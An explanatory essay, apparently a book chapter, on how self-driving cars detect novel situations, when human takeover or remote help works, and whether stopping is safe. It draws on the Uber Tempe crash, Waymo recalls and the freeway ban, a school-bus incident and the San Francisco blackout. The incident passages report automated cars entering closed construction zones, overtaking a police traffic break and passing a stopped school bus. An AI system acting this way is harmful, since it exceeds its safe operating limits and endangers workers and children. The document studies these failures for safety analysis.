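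$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average list, and $\Sigma$ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

Suppose two of the numbers stand for the brightness of the sky and the number of lit street lamps. In the training data they nearly always move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.9. One evening both are 1.5 standard deviations below average. Neither value is unusual by itself, but the combination scores 6.7, while an equally dark sky with many lit lamps would score only about 1.5. The detector would flag the power cut even if nobody had included power cuts in the car's model.

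This method measures how unfamiliar a scene looks, which is a poor guide to danger. A lorry painted to look like an aquarium may score high, while a row of cones across a slip road scores low because the training data contained many cones. Some scores can even be lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Networks trained to estimate the probability of small photographs of animals and vehicles have assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were absent from their training data, than to the photographs.

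Another method is to train several models for the same task, each from a different random starting point or on different data, and see whether they agree. On familiar scenes they should, because the data pushed them all towards the same answer. On unfamiliar scenes their answers tend to scatter. If model $k$ out of $K$ gives an event the probability $p_k$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these probabilities, the disagreement is

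$$D = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty of a forecast, from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit for an even chance.

Suppose four models estimate the chance that a pedestrian will step into the road. If all four put it at 50%, their disagreement is 0, and the scene is probably a familiar one in which pedestrians sometimes step out and sometimes don't. If two put it at 95% and two at 5%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement is about 0.7 bits, and the car should not rely on the forecast.

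But models with the same gap in their training data can agree on the wrong answer. If none of the data showed a flooded road, all four may mistake smooth brown water for tarmac with equal confidence. Running four large networks also takes roughly four times the computing power of running one, and the car must decide within a fraction of a second.

A system can compare predicted with observed motion without a record of its training data. Suppose the software predicts that a van will move 14 metres in the next second, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the van moves 11. The error is three standard deviations, which is large enough to investigate. If the standard deviation had been 3 metres, the same error would have been unremarkable. So the vaguer a model's predictions are, the larger its errors must be before this check detects them.

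Dinparastdjadid describes how a Waymo team combined its surprise measures with the distance between road users to separate real conflicts from harmless oddities. She reports that the combination identifies conflicts accurately, but she gives no error rates. The team's network predicted positions, and she expects the approach to extend to more abstract predictions, such as whether a driver will pass or yield. The approach is less useful for floodwater, cones and closure signs, which stay in place. It also needs an unbroken record of each object's movements.

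Finally, a monitor can check whether the car is still inside its operational design domain by comparing the car's position, the map, the time, the speed and the weather with a list of permitted conditions. Jha and colleagues recommended such a monitor because it is simple enough to verify. But it checks only what is on the list, and a weather warning may cover a whole city when the danger is a dip in one road.

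Engineers can run all four kinds of detector at once, since each misses different errors, but the false alarms add up. If each of four independent detectors raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary moments, at least one of them does so in nearly 4%.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real novelties are rare. Suppose that a detector catches 99% of novelties and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary moments, and that one moment in 10,000 is novel. Out of a million moments, 100 are novel, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises an alarm in 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is

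$$P(\text{novel} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098$$

or about one in a hundred. If a moment lasts one second, the car meets something novel roughly every three hours and raises a false alarm every 100 seconds.

Most detectors produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer needless stops but more missed dangers. The next table shows how sharply one rises as the other falls. It assumes that the scores for ordinary and novel moments follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a single threshold gives the 99% and 1% figures above.

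| False alarms, as a share of ordinary moments | Time between false alarms | Novelties missed, out of 100 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 seconds | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 seconds | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 17 minutes | 6 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 2.8 hours | 18 | 45% |
| 0.001% | 28 hours | 35 | 87% |

A robotaxi that stopped needlessly every 17 minutes would be irritating, and it would still miss six in every hundred novelties. Moving the threshold can't improve both figures; that requires a better detector, which would push the two curves further apart.

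The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the second row there are about 100 false alarms for every real one, so stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if a missed novelty does more than 100 times as much harm as a needless stop. Slowing by 10 kilometres an hour is far less disruptive than stopping, so much weaker evidence can justify it. This is a good argument for a graded response, in which a low score slows the car and a high score stops it.

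A car can also wait for two alarms in a row before responding. If the errors are independent, it still catches 98% of novelties, and about half of the alarms it responds to are real. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an odd shadow that causes one false alarm will probably still be there a second later. If the danger is real, a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour also travels another 14 metres during that second.

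### The Tempe crash

Uber's engineers chose to wait. Their company's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on her death in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

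The car was travelling at about 69 kilometres an hour and could brake to a halt in roughly 27 metres. Its radar detected Herzberg in time, 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was just over 100 metres away. But she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the board's findings quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

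The software kept relabelling her, and its prediction changed with the label. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would probably continue along its lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Because the software also discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, comparing predicted with observed motion could hardly expose the error. The relabelling was a strong sign that something was wrong, since a real object doesn't change from a car into a bicycle, but the system didn't treat it as a warning.

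The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid a collision by braking. It then delayed its response for one second, during which the car covered about 19 metres. Uber had built in this delay to let the software check the hazard or the driver take over, because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Based on the stopping distance given above, the car would have hit Herzberg at under 30 kilometres an hour, rather than about 63, if it had braked fully at once.

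Uber kept emergency braking off while the software was driving, again to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the safety driver to brake. Police concluded that the driver had been watching a television programme, but she told investigators that she had been checking the system's messages on the centre console. Video shows her looking down for about five seconds and looking up half a second before the impact. Uber had earlier put two employees in each test car, and some staff had warned managers that a person alone would struggle to stay alert.

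The board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was visually distracted, The Nation Thailand reports. Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The local police chief at first suggested that the collision was unavoidable, but her department later called it "entirely avoidable".

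### Closures that Waymo's cars did not recognise

Unlike Uber's prototype, which had a person in the driver's seat, Waymo's robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. In 2026, Waymo had to explain several of the robotaxis' errors to NHTSA. Its explanations are short, but they often indicate whether the car failed to recognize that something unexpected had happened or recognized it and then did the wrong thing.

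On 11 April one Waymo car drove past signs closing a freeway ramp in Phoenix, Arizona, and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the closure signs. Highway authorities had planned all these closures in advance, so Waymo could in principle have put them on its maps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures.

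This is the clearest example of a system failing to detect that something unexpected had happened. An out-of-distribution test might not have flagged anything in the scene, since signs and cones are ordinary objects. The error was in what the car inferred from them. Because the five cars ran the same software, they could all make the same mistake on the same day, and comparing their decisions would have revealed no disagreement.

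On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Under the second explanation, a car could have detected the cones and still steered through them to avoid something else, which a better detector wouldn't prevent.

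Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down does little harm if the car is wrong, so by the base-rate calculation it is a good response to weak evidence. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a zone anyway. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

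### Hazards that Waymo's cars recognised and misjudged

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road on 20 April, where the speed limit was 40 miles an hour (64 kilometres an hour). The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, but the water was impassable. The detection worked, but the response was too weak for the danger. Any graded response carries this risk, because slowing down, a sensible compromise when the hazard may be only a shadow, is not enough for a flood.

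Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, narrowed their operational design domain (ODD), using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that might flood. The remedy did not change how the software handled water. It used an ODD monitor to compensate for a poor response to a hazard the cars could already detect.

The monitor didn't keep every car out of floodwater. A month later, Waymo paused its service in Atlanta after flash floods. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that one car needed recovery and that, according to Waymo, floodwater temporarily held up a handful of others. A monitor that relies on weather information has difficulty with flash floods because water can collect on a road before anyone issues a warning.

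A separate recall in November concerned junctions where a person directs the traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The car had detected the unusual situation but seems to have stopped responding to it once the officer was hidden, even though a hidden officer is still directing traffic. A system needs to remember an unexpected observation for as long as its cause is likely to last. Uber's software had failed in a similar way when it lost Herzberg's earlier movements.

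The two kinds of failure need different repairs. If the car did not detect the hazard, engineers need better sensing, more varied training data or another detector. If it detected the hazard and carried on, they need to change how the car responds to an alarm. A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco also failed in the second way in 2023, when it detected a crash but misidentified the type of crash.

### The California freeway ban

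The June repair did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. Kelety (2026) reports both incidents in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* and adds that video of the second spread widely.

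In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Police use it to clear debris or to slow traffic before it reaches a crash. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder to overtake, and the police then blocked its way. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he saw police swerving with their lights on and stayed behind them.

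It is hard to say which kind of failure this was. The car evidently detected the patrol vehicles, because it steered round them. Its model may not have included the possibility that a weaving police car closes the whole road, so that it treated the patrol vehicles as slow traffic with a gap beside it. Or it may have recognised an emergency vehicle and applied the wrong rule. A motion-based detector should have done well here, because very few vehicles zigzag across a freeway at low speed. But it would have flagged the patrol car's behaviour as strange without identifying what it meant.

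California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the department's complaint that the latest incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective action by Waymo. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel.

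On 19 November the company filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury.

Fox Business reports that Waymo said in May its cars go through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the fleet went through them at least 370,000 times in the 37 days to 6 November, so eight incidents would be a failure rate of roughly one in 46,000. This probably understates the failure rate on freeways, since most of those zones are presumably on ordinary streets. If one in a hundred is on a freeway, the rate there is about one in 460.

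Failures as rare as one in 46,000 are very hard to find before release. A car with that error rate would handle 1,000 test closures without a mistake about 98% of the time, but the fleet would still make the error every five days. The estimate also counts only misses. Without a matching count of needless stops, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo has a poor detector or a reasonable one with a high threshold.

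Crash statistics also don't settle whether a system can tell that its model is wrong, because an undetected error usually does no damage. Waymo claims that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That could be true even of cars that drive into closed lanes, since most closed lanes have nobody in them to hit at that moment. A fleet can therefore accumulate many undetected errors before one causes a recorded crash.

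Installing a correction does not guarantee that it works. In November, NHTSA began to examine whether a software update from late 2025 had stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

The freeway ban still appears to be in force. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo had no final remedy for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways instead. The department will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its driverless cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them properly.

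## Whether a human can take over in time and do better

Even when a system detects that its model is wrong, calling on a human helps only if that person can act before the danger arrives and chooses better than the system would have. Researchers have been timing drivers' reactions for more than a decade, mostly in simulators.

### How quickly drivers take the controls

In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game on a tablet. After some minutes, a chime signals the participant to take over, perhaps because a broken-down car is blocking the lane. The takeover time is the time from the chime to the participant's first deliberate steering or braking.

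In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 takeover studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers were quicker when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or a vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at another task. The effect of practice makes the average a less reliable guide to real driving, where a driver's first takeover may come after months without a request. Takeover times also varied widely in conditions with slow averages, so the slowest drivers in those conditions took much longer than the average.

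Eriksson and Stanton measured that spread in 2017 with 26 drivers in a simulator at motorway speed. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds to take over with nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when reading, and the slowest took nearly 26 seconds. There was no emergency, so some of the delay was probably by choice. The researchers then repeated the exercise with 12 drivers in a Tesla on a public motorway. These drivers were generally faster, but they were supervising a level 2 system and should already have been watching the road.

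People respond faster but less well when they have less time. In a 2013 study, Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner, but checked their mirrors less and relied more on the brakes.

### Holding the wheel and understanding the road

A driver can grip the wheel long before knowing what is around the car. To measure how long this knowledge takes to form, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road. After each clip, they placed the cars they remembered on a plan of the road and judged how fast each was going. Their placement of the cars stopped improving once the clips reached 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

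In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before they could hold the car steadily in its lane.

| What has happened | Time | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver steers or brakes (average across studies) | 2.7 seconds | 38 metres | 98 metres |
| A viewer knows roughly where the other cars are | 7 to 12 seconds | 97 to 167 metres | 253 to 433 metres |
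| A viewer can judge their speeds | 20 seconds or more | 278 metres or more | 722 metres or more |
| The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator takes over | 26 seconds | 361 metres | 939 metres |

The times in the middle two rows start when the person looks at the road, so a driver who first has to put down a book needs longer. But a driver can brake for a stationary lorry without a complete picture of three lanes. The long times matter most when the right response depends on the other traffic, as at a junction with no working lights.

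Drivers can also fail to take over in time while looking at the hazard. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues reported in 2018 on 76 people who supervised a very reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour, until it failed to avoid an object in its path. Twenty-one hit the object, although they had been looking at it and many had their hands on the wheel. They wrongly expected the car to deal with the object, so they weren't surprised until it was too late to avoid a crash.

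### The ten seconds in the UN lane-keeping regulation

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, was the first international standard for a level 3 system. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways, at first up to 60 kilometres an hour and, under a later amendment, up to 130. The system may let the driver watch a video, but it must check that the driver is seated, belted and available. When it reaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving. If the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre.

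Ten seconds is nearly four times the average takeover time. It is in the middle of the range that Lu and colleagues found for locating other cars, but well short of what their viewers needed to judge speeds. The slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have needed longer, but under the regulation the car would then stop by itself. If a driver grabs the wheel after three seconds without understanding the scene, however, the car treats his grip as a takeover and gives him control instead of stopping. British transport officials were among those who questioned whether ten seconds was enough.

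If the car is about to hit something and avoiding it would take braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, the regulation requires the system to perform an emergency manoeuvre itself rather than rely on the driver. At 130 kilometres an hour the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds, and many surprises first become visible closer than that. The takeover request is therefore useful for surprises that develop slowly, such as fading lane markings or worsening rain.

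### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, two trained pilots failed to recover an Airbus A330 after an unexpected sensor failure made the autopilot hand them control. They were awake in their seats and had more than four minutes to act. The plane was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed, giving the flight computers conflicting readings. The autopilot and automatic thrust control then disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

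An alarm alerted the crew that the autopilot was off, and messages on their screens listed systems that had been lost or degraded. According to the French accident investigators, none of those messages identified the cause, which was inconsistent airspeed readings. The crew had to infer the cause from its effects.

The pilot flying announced that he had the controls within about two seconds, which was an excellent takeover by the usual measure. About ten seconds later the crew remarked that they had lost the speed readings. The procedure for that was to hold a set pitch and thrust, which would have kept the aircraft flying safely, but neither pilot called for it. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

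The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the danger was the stall. The stall warning also became misleading, because the computers rejected airspeed readings below a certain value. It stopped when the aircraft was flying most slowly and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The captain returned from his rest about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not make sense of the situation either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the handover, killing all 228 people on board.

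The investigators also reviewed thirteen earlier cases in which similar aircraft lost their airspeed readings, and those crews had kept control. So pilots can usually manage this handover, and one crash can't show that the computer would have done better. The crash does show that reacting quickly is of little use by itself. Like the pilots of Aeroperú Flight 603, the crew that crashed had to rely on the same faulty readings as the computer. When a car hands over because its cameras disagree, the driver can at least see the road directly.

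### How fast a remote helper can answer

For a robotaxi, the human is a remote helper. Waymo reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 helpers are on duty worldwide at any time for its fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. The median one-way delay for a message between a car and a helper is 150 milliseconds if the helper is in the United States and 250 milliseconds if the helper is abroad.

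A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about two metres in 150 milliseconds and three and a half metres in 250. Those delays are small compared with the time a person needs to look at the scene and answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a comparison of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Markey's office found no research on what delay is dangerous for remote assistance, where the car keeps driving itself. Among the companies that gave figures, typical one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500.

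The senator wrote to the companies in February 2026, and their replies agree that helpers are not there to prevent collisions. Interiano (2026) states in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* that the company's driverless lorries must stay safe even if no helper responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo says the average time from request to answer, including the helper's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds", and that the car resolves the great majority of its questions before anyone answers.

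In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour (27 kilometres an hour) braked but struck a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote helper became involved after the collision, calling the emergency services and later guiding the car to the kerb.

Advice that takes seconds to arrive helps mainly when the car has already slowed or stopped, and then only if it is right.

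### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent a helper in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

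Nobody was hurt. In this case, consulting the helper turned a correct action into an illegal one. The safety board has not determined why the helper was wrong. The senator's office wonders whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence played a part, but neither seems likely, because the helper was in Michigan and the bus wasn't moving.

Waymo's cars can reject advice, and the senator's office asks why this one didn't. Part of the answer may lie in how much weight the car gave to a single reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car was 90% sure the signals were active, and that helpers answer such questions wrongly one time in 20. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives

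$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{"No"}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

so the car should still think there is nearly one chance in three that children are boarding. Waiting a little longer costs almost nothing by comparison. For a "No" to bring the probability below 1%, helpers would have to be wrong less than once in about 900 answers. A car that asks a question and then obeys the answer regardless is treating the helper as infallible, like the perfect human in the simplest version of the off-switch game.

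Drivers at the scene did no better. Five other passenger cars passed the same bus while it was stopped, one of them before the helper replied and in the same direction as the Waymo car. A single incident is little evidence of how often helpers are wrong. Waymo trains its helpers for each type of request, retests them every six months and withdraws certification at once after a mistake. But it keeps its logs of incidents involving helpers confidential, and all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often helpers step in. Outsiders therefore can't estimate the helpers' error rate, on which the case for asking them depends.

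### The San Francisco blackout

The school-bus case involved one car and one helper. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation in San Francisco cut power to nearly a third of the city, and hundreds of cars needed helpers at the same time.

Some traffic lights had failed by noon, according to Waymo's filing to the state's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), but the cars had no notable trouble at them for several hours. At about 3 pm the company began to recall some cars to their depots because its own buildings were losing power. At about 5 pm the cars' requests for confirmation at dark junctions rose far above their usual volume. Waymo doesn't explain the timing, though the sun had just set, and an unlit junction is harder to read at night. Helpers took longer to answer, and cars waiting for them stood still at junctions. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and sped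 up parking the cars or bringing them back. Service resumed in most of the city the next day.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could usually handle them. The weak point was the confirmation check, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller. The check had worked in smaller outages.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. The figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis given by city officials and local news reports seems to be a count of stops, since only 829 cars were there.

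The telephone line for emergency crews also jammed. Fire crews needed that line to get stalled cars out of their way. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one dispatcher waited 53 minutes for an answer.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that several experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the mobile network between the cars and their helpers. Waymo's account points to the backlog instead. Smith had raised both possibilities, and also that the helpers may have suggested moves that the cars rejected as unsafe. He added that companies often manage these queues badly, and that sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

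Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate here, because the software required a car to wait for an answer, and that rule made sense only while the managers could supply enough answers.

### How the queue grows

Some invented figures show how quickly such a rule can fail. Suppose 70 helpers each need 30 seconds to deal with a request, so they clear 140 a minute. In a blackout, 1,000 cars each send a request every five minutes, which makes 200 a minute. The backlog grows by 60 a minute, so after ten minutes 600 requests are waiting and a new one will wait more than four minutes.

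That assumes requests keep arriving at the same rate, which they might if new cars kept entering the area or if stopped cars blocked others that then asked for help too. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If a waiting car sends nothing new, the queue limits itself, because fewer cars are left moving to ask. With $N$ cars, a time $T$ between one car's requests while it is moving, and a capacity of $C$ answers a minute, the number of stopped cars $Q$ settles where requests match answers:

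$$\frac{N - Q}{T} = C \quad\text{so}\quad Q = N - CT$$

In the example, $Q$ is $1{,}000 - 140 \times 5 = 300$. The queue stops growing only because nearly a third of the fleet is standing still.

The next table changes one number at a time and ignores chance fluctuations. The formula applies while every helper is busy, and in the last two rows every stopped car has a helper dealing with it.

| Situation | Cars stopped at any moment | Time from request to answer |
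|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cars, 70 helpers, 30 seconds a request | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| Each request takes 45 seconds | 533 | 5.7 minutes |
| The fleet doubles to 2,000 cars | 1,300 | 9.3 minutes |
| 100 helpers instead of 70 | about 90 | 30 seconds |
| Each car asks every ten minutes instead of every five | about 50 | 30 seconds |

Doubling the fleet more than quadruples the number of stopped cars, because all the extra cars end up in the queue. Helpers would probably also answer more slowly in a real blackout, when each junction is dark and crowded. The figure of 70 is also generous for Waymo, because its helpers on duty serve every city and each may answer only the types of request they are certified to handle.

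On an ordinary day, the same 70 people would seem far too many. Suppose each of the 1,000 cars requests help once every 50 minutes, because of a badly parked van, say, or a bag in the road. That makes 20 requests a minute, which keeps ten helpers busy. Because the causes are independent, more than 35 requests would arrive in only about one minute in a thousand. A manager who saw months of such data could conclude that 70 helpers were four times as many as the busiest minutes required.

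A blackout breaks the assumption that cars need human help independently of one another. Every car in the district needs help for the same reason, so demand rises tenfold at once, and records of ordinary days wouldn't show that this could happen. The bigger the fleet in one city, the more cars a single event can affect. Insurers face the same problem with floods, so they set aside money for floods differently than for kitchen fires.

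When many cars meet the same surprise, however, many of their questions have much the same answer. If a helper establishes that the power is out across a district, every car there can use that information. In San Francisco the cars waited for confirmation one junction at a time, much as the car in the first section logged ten dark lights as ten separate faults.

### Whether more staff and better tools would be enough

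One reply is that these are management faults, which a company can correct. In the table, either 30 more helpers or half as many requests would remove the queue. Waymo says it has made both kinds of change.

The better documented changes reduce the number of requests. By the end of January 2026 the company had an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region send fewer requests, so they can proceed "more decisively", but humans also check fewer of the crossings. If a car there misreads a working red light as dark, it is less likely to send a request than before.

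There is less evidence on staffing. At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo's head of product management said the company can add helpers as demand rises. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that another representative spoke of better staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people the company had added. Waymo also told the hearing that it now sorts operational problems by priority, according to SFCTA, the local transportation authority. An outside audit of the helper programme in 2025 examined training and working practices and found that Waymo followed the industry's guidelines, but this evidently didn't prevent the backlog that December.

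Other companies describe a simpler remedy. Zoox told the senator in its letter that it tracks how busy its helpers are in real time and will bring in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Taking cars off the road works even when the company can't find more helpers, provided it acts early. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began, but in the example above the queue would have reached most of its final length within ten minutes.

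Regulators could require spare capacity. According to Cyprus Mail, Koopman and the engineer Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety agency, want extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size, and Cummings wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. From July 2026, a California law requires companies to connect emergency crews to a human within 30 seconds. That should help a dispatcher on the telephone, but the law doesn't limit how long a car can wait for advice.

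Cummings also told Axios that a power cut is "not an edge case" in California, which supports the view that better planning would have prevented this backlog. It also makes the blackout an easy test, because the cars already had a rule for dark signals and the helpers only had to confirm it. A surprise the software has no rule for would require longer answers from the helpers, and the company could not prepare a regional marker for it in advance.

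On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service there again after cars stopped at junctions and in the road (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo had not yet said whether those cars were waiting for helpers.

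## Whether stopping is safe

A car that stops to wait for a helper can't run into anyone, but other vehicles can run into it, and it can block people who urgently need to get past.

Kröger and Brettin explain in *Automated vehicles* (2026) that a minimal risk condition is the lowest-risk state the car could reach at the time, and that its risk may still be higher than anyone would accept.

### Where a stopped car is in danger

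Stopping is least dangerous when traffic is slow, the car is out of the way and no other car is stopping for the same reason. Drivers on city streets expect parked vans and waiting taxis and usually have time to go round them, but motorway drivers don't expect a stationary car in a lane.

Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 50 kilometres an hour he needs about 35 metres to stop behind a stationary car, and at 130 he needs about 147. If a bend or a lorry hides the car until he is 100 metres away, he can stop easily from 50, but from 130 he will hit it at about 93 kilometres an hour unless he can swerve.

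Braking can also cause a crash. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car lost its connection and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. A rear-end collision was likely even if the car braked no harder than a human would. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the driver behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance they cover while reacting. At 50 kilometres an hour that is about 21 metres, and many city drivers leave less.

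On a railway crossing, stopping is nearly always wrong. A heavy freight train can need more than a kilometre to stop. Railway safety organisations advise a driver trapped between lowered barriers to drive through them, because breaking a barrier is far less harmful than being hit by a train. An automated car that always stopped for obstacles would stop at the barrier and stay on the tracks.

### Spacecraft safe mode

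Spacecraft engineers have decades of experience with systems that stop for a human. When a spacecraft detects a fault it can't resolve, it usually enters safe mode. It switches off whatever it doesn't need, turns so that it has power and can communicate with Earth, and waits for instructions.

NASA's New Horizons probe stopped its normal work and waited for engineers on 4 July 2015, ten days before it reached Pluto, after its main computer became overloaded. A radio signal took about four and a half hours each way, yet engineers had the probe working normally again within three days. It was still moving towards Pluto at about 50,000 kilometres an hour, but waiting was safe because it was coasting through empty space on a path that engineers could predict.

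During the flyby, the same response would have wasted the only chance to study Pluto up close. Engineers therefore used a different mode for those days, in which the probe would recover from a fault and resume its observations.

Stopping is even riskier during orbit insertion. The spacecraft has to fire its engine for long enough as it passes the planet, or it will fly on into space. When NASA's Cassini entered orbit around Saturn in 2004, the burn took about 96 minutes, and sending a question to Earth and getting an answer would have taken nearly three hours. Engineers programmed Cassini to continue the burn through most faults and to switch to a spare engine if necessary.

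In December 2010, a blocked valve disturbed the engine of Japan's Akatsuki probe, and the probe shut the engine down less than three minutes into a 12-minute burn. It entered safe mode, missed Venus and circled the Sun for five years before engineers could try again. Waiting for instructions from Earth could not have saved the first attempt, but continuing might not have saved it either, because the engine was already failing.

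A spacecraft landing on Mars takes about seven minutes to get from the top of the atmosphere to the ground, and it cannot pause on the way. During the Curiosity rover's landing in 2012, a second computer ran a simpler landing program so that it could finish the landing if the first computer failed.

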